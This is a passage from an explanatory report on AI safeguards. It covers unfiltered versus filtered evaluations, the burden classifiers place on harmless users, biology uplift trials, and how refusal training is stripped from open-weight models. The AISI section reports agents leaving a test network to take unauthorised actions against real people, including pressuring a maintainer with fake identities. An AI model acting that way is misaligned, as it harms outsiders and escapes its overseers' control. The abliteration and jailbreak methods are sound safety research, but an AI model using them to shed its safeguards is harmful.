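The same four researchers had argued for publishing both kinds of result in an earlier paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). Suppose two models in the toolkit both score 0.04 with their safeguards on, but one has little dangerous knowledge and the other has a great deal that it refuses to share. If both lose their safeguards and comply with nearly every request, the first rises to little more than the 0.25 that guessing alone would give, while the second rises to about 0.8. A developer can tell only from the unfiltered results which model needs strong protection or should not have its weights released.

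Reporting only the unfiltered result is also misleading, because most people can't use the unfiltered model. A developer could report alarming abilities without showing that its filters block them, and critics could cite the same figures as if any customer could get that help from the model.

In 2025, the makers of open-weight models published little of either kind. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish the methods or results. Alibaba reported low compliance rates for Qwen 2.5, apparently without trying to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek published no safety evaluations.

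Companies that keep their weights private now publish more about what their models can do without filters. The blogger onyxdigital found that the Opus 5 system card states, for each of four cyber benchmarks, that Anthropic ran the test with its safeguards off. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant says the company runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards. Turning off system-level safeguards presumably leaves the model's refusal training in place, unlike testing a helpful-only model, and "before safeguards" can refer to either kind of test. A report is more useful if it names the safeguards that were off.

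Attackers can use a published unfiltered score to choose which model is worth the effort, but developers already advertise what their models can do, and a score doesn't help anyone remove a filter. Testers can also publish results while withholding the most sensitive material, as Dombrowski and colleagues did when they released their harmful questions but no answers.

### What filters cost harmless users

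Filters also need to be tested on users who mean no harm. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which they stopped something dangerous, so it is not a rate of false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake).

Most of the interruptions probably affected harmless users, because attackers are rare. For example, if one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers fired in 5% of all sessions, they would interrupt 500 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 499 of those would be harmless. The real number of attackers is unknown, but any number close to this one would give a similar result.

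An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted all of those and no others, the overall rate would be 2%, but biologists could hardly use the product for their work. Fable 5's launch came close to this. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

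Anthropic reports that in blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 but passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so biologists using it mostly got the kind of answer that the scientists usually liked less. The scientists were judging their employer's new product, though the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

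Another test shows why Anthropic hesitated to unblock this work. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so a filter can't simply allow the useful part.

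August's narrower biology filter mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, who could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with clinical tasks. It did little for the researchers who had lost most, because their professional queries stayed blocked. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Fallbacks fell by 85%, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of such requests the classifier misses.

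Security professionals faced a similar problem. After the Amazon researchers' jailbreak in June, Anthropic found that every older or rival model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, even though it described that behaviour as routine defensive work. The classifier stopped defenders from using Fable 5 for something that attackers could do with many other models, which is hard to justify by uplift alone.

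Anthropic puts stricter filters on its more capable models. For example, it gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable than Mythos 5. Users who need the strongest model for security work therefore face the most blocking unless they have vetted access.

The model's own refusals seem to be a smaller part of the problem. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card reports very low refusal rates for harmless prompts related to Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. These topics differ from the research and security work that the classifiers cover, so the result is only weak evidence about specialists' experience. But it suggests that Fable 5 will seldom refuse everyday questions unnecessarily.

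Whether the filters' remaining drawbacks are acceptable depends on what users would have had without them. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that ordinary users were never going to get Mythos, and that without the filters Anthropic would not have released Fable, so those users would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%. This is a good answer to most complaints from the general public. It doesn't address the complaint of a biologist who got Opus for nearly every professional question, and it doesn't show that Anthropic had to make the filters as broad as it did.

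### The UK institute's tests with classifiers off

Tests without filters can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, regularly has AI agents attack simulated computer networks. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

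AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents left the simulated network and took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that several came close to succeeding.

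The agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and the set-up made that unusually hard. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people or to limit their internet use. These conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not be certain when an agent understood that its actions were real. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that AISI and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 carried on after someone told it that its targets were real.

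Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). Both models ran without their classifiers, so these figures don't measure what the classifiers would have prevented. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than nine separate incidents would be.

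AISI recorded no such actions in the remaining 44 runs, which it divided among five other models, so turning off classifiers was not enough by itself to produce the behaviour. Those models may have been better behaved, or they may have lacked the ability to attempt anything so elaborate. Constantin reports that when Anthropic later replayed the same situation with newer models, they began the attack far less often than Mythos 5. Both comparisons are between different models, so neither measures the effect of the filter.

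To measure that effect, AISI would have needed to repeat the runs with filters on, but the default filters might not have provided a useful comparison. They stopped every CyScenarioBench trial at the first prompt. If they had done the same here, no agent would have got far enough to overstep, and the runs would not have tested whether the filters can detect when an authorised exercise turns into an attack on outsiders.

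Tests with the filters that vetted customers get would be more informative. AISI stressed that its test conditions did not reflect how developers offer these models to the public. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Project Glasswing members received Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI's set-up was therefore closer to normal use for them than for the public, though their tasks and network controls may have been quite different.

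Anthropic disclosed four other incidents of this kind, all in cyber evaluations built by the same partner. The partner told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic ran those tests without its cyber safeguards too, and calls this standard practice. Testers who switch off a model's filters to measure its ability therefore need other ways to contain it. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

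## Trials of whether people can do more harm with an unfiltered model

Benchmarks such as those in the Safety Gap Toolkit measure what a model will answer, but not what a person can do with the answer. A novice may not know what to ask, may miss an error in the reply, or may lack the practical skill to follow a correct instruction. Many benchmarks are also now so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows AI systems quickly approaching perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one.

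Most of these trials compare people using a model and the internet with people using only the internet, so they measure the effect of the model, not of its filters. If people with an unfiltered model score 60 on a task and people with only the internet score 40, the model adds 20 points, which is roughly the most a filter could have prevented. But people with a filtered version of the same model might still have gained all or none of those points, and the trial doesn't measure how many.

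The trials described here all concern biology. In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so automated tests such as the one with Claude Opus 5.5 come closer to measuring the harm directly. They still don't include the person who has to choose a target and notice when the model goes wrong.

### The first studies

Only the oldest trial directly compared a filtered model with an unfiltered version. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant used two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The "Base" version kept its refusal training. The "Spicy" version was an uncensored copy that other developers had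 made and the researchers had trained further on virology papers.

The participants played bioterrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic flu virus. They had one to three hours and could search the web. The researchers told them to make their malicious purpose obvious, so that Base's refusals would stand in for those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Base almost always refused openly malicious requests, and Spicy nearly always tried to answer them. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close.

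The study had no internet-only group. This is a serious gap, because the researchers wrote that online sources and scientific publications contain enough information to map out several feasible routes. Spicy may have told participants little they couldn't have found with a search engine. OpenAI later made the same objection to several early studies, including this one, arguing that a model's ability to share dangerous information doesn't show that it makes the information easier to get.

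The comparison between the two versions was also weak. Participants used both side by side, so what they learned from one could affect how they used the other. One participant used advice from Spicy to get past Base's refusals. Participants were also told to admit to malicious intent, which probably exaggerated the difference, since a real attacker would lie. According to Gopal and colleagues, Base had the same capabilities as Spicy, and users could get at them with a laborious jailbreak.

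The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, no matter how good the models' safeguards were. Their experiment supports the claim about safeguards, because the altered model helped people who openly said they meant harm, but the claim about future capability was a forecast.

RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack while playing malicious non-state actors (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Some teams had only the internet, and others had the internet and a language model (RAND, 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*). According to Walsh (2024), RAND recruited 15 groups of three. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an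 attack.

The teams appear to have used ordinary versions of the models with the filters on. The null result could therefore mean that the models had little useful information to give, or that they refused to give it. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have hidden a modest effect. Walsh warned against treating either this study or the one OpenAI published the same month as conclusive.

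OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The experts had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants completed five written research tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. The human graders did not know who had used the model.

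Only the experts could use the research-only GPT-4, which answered risky biology questions without refusing. The students with model access used the standard version, with its refusals in place. On a ten-point scale, model access raised average accuracy by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though the company noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

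OpenAI did not test both versions of the model on similar people, so its study can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of expertise. The experts knew more biology than the students and asked more detailed questions. The research-only model also differed in other ways, such as writing longer lists. The 0.63-point difference between the experts' gain and the students' therefore can't be attributed to the missing refusals.

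In the study, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', although both counts include a few technical errors. OpenAI observed that students spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around the standard model's safety mechanisms. This suggests that dealing with refusals took them some effort, but the study doesn't show how much better they would have done without the filter.

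### Anthropic's planning trials

By 2025, trials with newer models showed larger effects on written tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors.

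Results like these affected which filters Anthropic put on its public models. The company decided it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 with classifiers that block a narrow class of dangerous biological and other weapons-related content. The trial did not test those classifiers, because the participants who had the model used it without safeguards.

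The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of that non-profit's comparison of AI companies, reports that the groups had only eight to ten people each and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

Opus 4 seemed to help experts less. For the model's system card, Anthropic had a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity test several helpful-only versions over two days. The specialist found the model somewhat helpful in at least one area but concluded that it was unlikely to increase experts' abilities to a substantially concerning degree. The test relied on one person's judgement and had no control group.

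In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol; the best one had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 a notable level of ability. It also stressed that even a perfect protocol would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work to do.

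Ten other biologists used Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic says the Mythos groups used a helpful-only model but does not say this about the Opus 4.6 group. If Opus 4.6 kept its refusal training, refusals could explain part of the difference between the two groups. The small samples also make the comparison uncertain. In an earlier trial, ten people who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though they had four days instead of three.

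Anthropic also had the helpful-only Mythos Preview attempt the protocol five times on its own, with extra tools. Those attempts averaged 4.0 failures each, so trained biologists working with the model did about as well as the model alone.

In a separate trial, ten biologists tried to plan a biological catastrophe using Mythos Preview. Expert graders found no plan that was both much better because of the model and likely to succeed. Some graders noticed that the model had developed users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Anthropic does not report a control group for this trial, so it is better evidence of how good the plans were than of how much the model helped.

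### Novices in a physical laboratory

Someone with a good written protocol may still be unable to carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people followed basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with Claude and others with only the internet. The study found no sign that Claude improved their performance. All the participants did surprisingly well, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

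Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, which they reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

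The participants received goals but no protocols. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The models ran without their safety classifiers but probably kept their refusal training, since Hong and colleagues do not mention removing it. Participants also had little reason to ask for anything the models would refuse, because they were doing permitted work with harmless materials.

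Four of 77 people (5.2%) in the model group completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It found no significant effect on its main outcome, but it couldn't rule out one large enough to matter.

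Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the model group than in the internet group, though this did not consistently lead to more finished tasks.

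After seeing that the trial had produced too few successes, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that access to an AI model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the researchers put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison does, but it depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

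### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. The longest task took up to 13 hours.

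Access to models raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are ratios of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

People with models did no better than people without them on a long virology problem for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding and explaining information. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most question sets.

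In this study the models kept their filters. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting relevant information despite safeguards. In the body of the paper they make a weaker claim, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. They used AI models to look for signs of difficulty in what participants had written, so a person who never triggered a filter, or who did but didn't mention it, would count as having had no difficulty.

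The 89.6% figure may also count something other than people. A share of a group can round to 89.6% only if the group has at least 48 members, and probably fewer people than that had access to a model.

The study still shows that novices got a lot of help on these problems from models with standard filters. It does not show that the filters would fail against dangerous requests, because participants were answering benchmark questions and had little reason to reveal or hide a harmful purpose. No participants used an unfiltered version, which might have helped them more.

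### Why the results differ

The table shows how little the trials have in common. "Internet" means people who had the internet but no AI model.

| Trial | People | Filters on the models used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues (2023) | 17 of mixed skill | Refusal training removed from Spicy, kept on Base | Each other | Spicy answered far more; nobody completed the task |
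| Mouton and colleagues (2024) | 15 teams of three | Apparently on | Internet | No measurable effect |
| OpenAI (2024), experts | 50 | No refusals | Internet | +0.88 points out of 10, not significant |
| OpenAI (2024), students | 50 | On | Internet | +0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic (2025), Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | "Safeguards removed" | Internet | Much better plans |
| Anthropic (2026), Mythos Preview | 12, and 6 with internet | Refusal training absent (helpful-only) | Internet | Significantly better protocols, none complete |
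| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Classifiers off | Internet | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | On | Internet | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |

The age of the models probably explains part of the pattern. The RAND and OpenAI studies used models from 2023, and Anthropic found much larger effects on written plans in 2025. But Hong and Zhang both used models from about mid-2025, so age explains little of the difference between their results. Filters can't easily explain that difference either, because Zhang found the larger effect with filters on, while Hong found little effect with classifiers off.

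The type of task is a better explanation. In the laboratory, participants had to handle equipment and judge by eye whether cells were healthy, and video may teach these skills better than text. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any individual AI model.

Mistakes by the models held novices back, as well as their own lack of manual skill. Novices did better than the researchers had expected at growing cells, a task that supposedly requires a lot of hands-on training. They struggled to assemble DNA, where models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could therefore help with some laboratory work even if they never get better at teaching manual skills. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the newest models.

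How much a model helps also depends on how well people use it. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat novices using them. In Hong's, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though many tasks involved judging something by eye. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use without better judgement may not help much.

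Experts may gain less from a model because they already know more, but they are also better at spotting its mistakes. When Anthropic asked specialists to assess Mythos Preview, several said it helped most in fields they knew least about. One warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Ratings of how helpful a model seems, including the participants' preference for Spicy in the 2023 hackathon, are therefore poor evidence of uplift.

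### A trial that would measure the filter

To find out how much a filter prevents, researchers would need to take one model, use it at two filter settings and assign people to them at random. Everyone would get the same task, training and time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in success larger than chance would be due to the filter. A third group, with only the internet, would show how much of the model's help the filter removes:

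share of uplift prevented = (U − F) / (U − I)

Suppose participants' success rate is 50% with the unfiltered model and 20% with only the internet, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If the rate with the filtered model is 25%, the filter prevents 25 of those 30 points, or about 83% of the uplift. If the rate is 45%, the filter prevents only about 17%. A trial without a filtered-model group would measure the same 30-point uplift in both cases.

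The filtered group would need the product the public gets, including any fallback to a weaker model. Participants should be free to lie about their purpose and to rephrase and retry blocked requests, and the researchers should pay them more if they succeed. Otherwise, the trial would measure how well the filter stops people who make no effort to get past it.

Choosing a task for these trials is difficult because a harmless one may not trigger the filter, and a dangerous one would teach participants something they shouldn't know. A developer could instead train a classifier to block a harmless procedure as though it were dangerous. The results would apply to real filters only to the extent that the classifier resembled them.

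The trial would also need to be large if success were rare. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% with the filter to 10% without it, at the usual 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues had 77 in their larger group. About 97 people per group would be enough for an easier task that 40% completed with the filter and 60% without it. Measuring how many steps people complete could reduce the number further, though someone who completes more steps may still be unable to finish the procedure.

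Safety precautions make trials of this size expensive. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks, and had participants sign confidentiality agreements. The experts in its trial worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones. The company limited the number of participants because each new trial exposes more people to information about biological threats.

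As with the automated tests, outsiders could run this trial without a developer's help only on an open-weight model. A trial of a hosted model's filters would also benefit from a group using an uncensored copy of an open-weight model, because blocking a request does little good if the same person can download a model that helps them just as much.

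## Removing refusals from models whose weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training is usually the only safeguard left. Researchers have known since 2023 that people can remove it cheaply. Some have since measured whether it is harder to remove from newer models, and others have tried to build safeguards that last.

### Why refusal training is fragile

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it processes hundreds of billions of words or more. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and can work without erasing the knowledge it teaches the model to withhold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study that calls such late training a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place.

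Dombrowski and colleagues found with the Safety Gap Toolkit that models kept their knowledge after losing their refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites research suggesting that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. It also cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up only about 3% of the total. Someone who holds the weights can therefore change a small part of the model and keep the rest.

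For the same reason, removing refusals adds little ability. In one test that Young cites, it raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that retraining on a handful of harmful examples could undo much of a model's safety training. The same year, Simon Lermen and two co-authors removed the refusals of Llama 2, including its 70-billion-parameter version, for less than $200. Andy Arditi and colleagues explained part of this in 2024. They found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on one simple feature of each model's internal activity, and that suppressing it stopped the refusals and left most other behaviour intact.

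Arditi's finding led to a type of weight edit called abliteration, which removes refusals without retraining the model. According to *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), this takes minutes on consumer hardware. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and need much bigger machines, but anyone who can run one already has much of the equipment needed to edit it.

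### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

People can also remove refusals without meaning to. Qi's 2023 study found that retraining a model on harmless data can weaken them. A company might retrain an open-weight model on its own documents to make it better at answering customers. The new model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, and the company may never notice if it tests only customer questions. If the company then publishes the model or offers it online, malicious users could get a less filtered model without having to weaken the refusals themselves.

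Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to test both deliberate removal and accidental loss of refusals. It tests deliberate removal by retraining a model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and accidental loss by retraining on up to 1,000 examples that contain only safe answers.

A safeguard against accidental removal of refusals is useful if it survives most ordinary retraining, because honest users don't want to defeat it and can restore the refusals once they notice the loss. A safeguard against deliberate removal has to survive the best attack anybody tries. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) treat these as separate problems and argue that a method which only prevents accidents is still progress, as long as its developers don't claim it does more.

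O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked well before they retrained the model but quickly lost its effect afterward, even though the retraining text was ordinary and unrelated to biology.

### Newer models compared with their predecessors

Developers have had several years to respond to these findings, so refusals might be harder to remove from newer models. The developer of a recent editing method has claimed that older methods, which target specific features linked to refusal, increasingly fail on new models. In November 2026, Young tested this on five pairs of models, each pair from one family and released 9 to 23 months apart. He edited every model with several older methods and with the recent one, which changes the weights more broadly, and gave each method the same nominal search budget.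 He then counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After older methods (average) | After the recent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
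| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Whether refusals became harder to remove depended on the model and the method. The older methods worked much less well on Olmo 3.1 than on its predecessor, but the recent method worked about equally well on both. The recent method worked better on Gemma 4, which refused 0.6% of the requests afterwards, than on Gemma 2, which refused 26.6%. Some of the increases in the table also reflect a higher starting point, because the newer Qwen and Mistral models refused more before editing.

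Many of these differences could be chance. Young ran each edit only once on the larger models. From repeated edits on the two small models, he estimated that a single result has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. The difference between two single results then has a standard deviation of about 13 points (9.2 × √2), so even a gap of 25 points between two models could be noise. Only the OLMo increase under the older methods was distinguishable from noise by both of his estimates of this variation.

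Even that increase doesn't show that Olmo 3.1's refusals are hard to remove. Young also tested eight altered models that others had already published, and four refused less often than his own best version of the same model. A public copy of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the requests, against 10.8% for his best version, with almost no loss of general ability. His figures reflect a fixed amount of searching, and people who tried harder or knew more did better.

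The study has other limits. Young didn't preregister it, and he used an automatic judge to identify refusals without checking it against human ratings of the edited models. None of the models he tested had more than about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Still, the study offers no evidence that developers can rely on ordinary refusal training to withstand removal in newer models.

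### Training meant to resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to train models so that retraining can't easily restore the harmful behaviour. Representation Noising (RepNoise), a 2024 method, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise, in the hope of leaving an attacker nothing to recover. Its developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

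Tamirisa and colleagues described a more elaborate method, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR first scrambles the model's representations of dangerous subjects, much as RepNoise does. It then simulates attacks that retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. They tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights.

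Qi and colleagues repeated both teams' own attacks on the protected models those teams had published. The RepNoise developers had removed all randomness from their test, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues restored the randomness and ran each attack five times. In two attack settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

TAR failed in a similar way. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25% on the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, no better than guessing. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

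Average results can make a defence look much stronger than it is. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The attacker can then keep the successful copy and share it.

Qi and colleagues also found signs that TAR had hidden some of the knowledge without removing it. When they put the same questions to an early version in a slightly different format, it scored above 45% without any retraining. TAR's developers independently released a version that fixed this weakness. But the new version often wrote nonsense when asked a set of basic biology questions that included "What is microbiology?"

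The corrected model also got worse outside biology. Its score on a test of simple maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did, at 32% instead of 22% on one benchmark and 19% instead of 4% on another. The new training may have undone part of its earlier refusal training. Even if the safeguard had been durable, a developer would have little reason to release a model that had lost this much ability.

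These tests covered two methods on fairly small models, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They want developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands. They compare this to rating a safe as able to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so that buyers know it will open eventually.

Later work has found weaknesses that neither team set out to prevent. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that attacks requiring no retraining and very little computing power raised success rates against recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests should cover this class of attack, because people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change its weights.

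### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. Unlike the filters around a hosted model, this filtering happens before anyone can use the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

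Their system first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the training data. The researchers left the other 8% out of the main phase of training. For a shorter final phase, they also tried a less strict version, using a classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and restore them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

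The filtered models performed far worse on the targeted subjects. They did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that presented each possible answer separately. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training, whose protection failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. Harmless retraining did not restore the knowledge, so filtering also guards against someone undoing the protection by accident.

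But the attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anybody able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The biology text they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a collection of dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. It is unknown how much such a collection would help an attacker. An attacker who could get the material from another open-weight model would have little reason to retrain this one.

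Filtering the training data failed most clearly when the researchers gave the models the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well because they could still understand and use text they had never seen in training. Circuit breaking made them much worse at this, so the researchers suggest combining it with filtering. No combination they tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

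O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the dangerous text can also read it without the model. In Zhang's trial with novices, models gave no advantage on the virology problem for which everyone had the key paper, which supports this argument. That was only one problem, though, and a more capable model might explain a difficult text to someone who couldn't have followed it alone.

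The same weakness could be useful to a company that hosts its models. The company could leave dual-use material out of the training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult that database only in vetted users' sessions. Someone who stole or jailbroke the model would then get a version without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggested this arrangement but did not test it.

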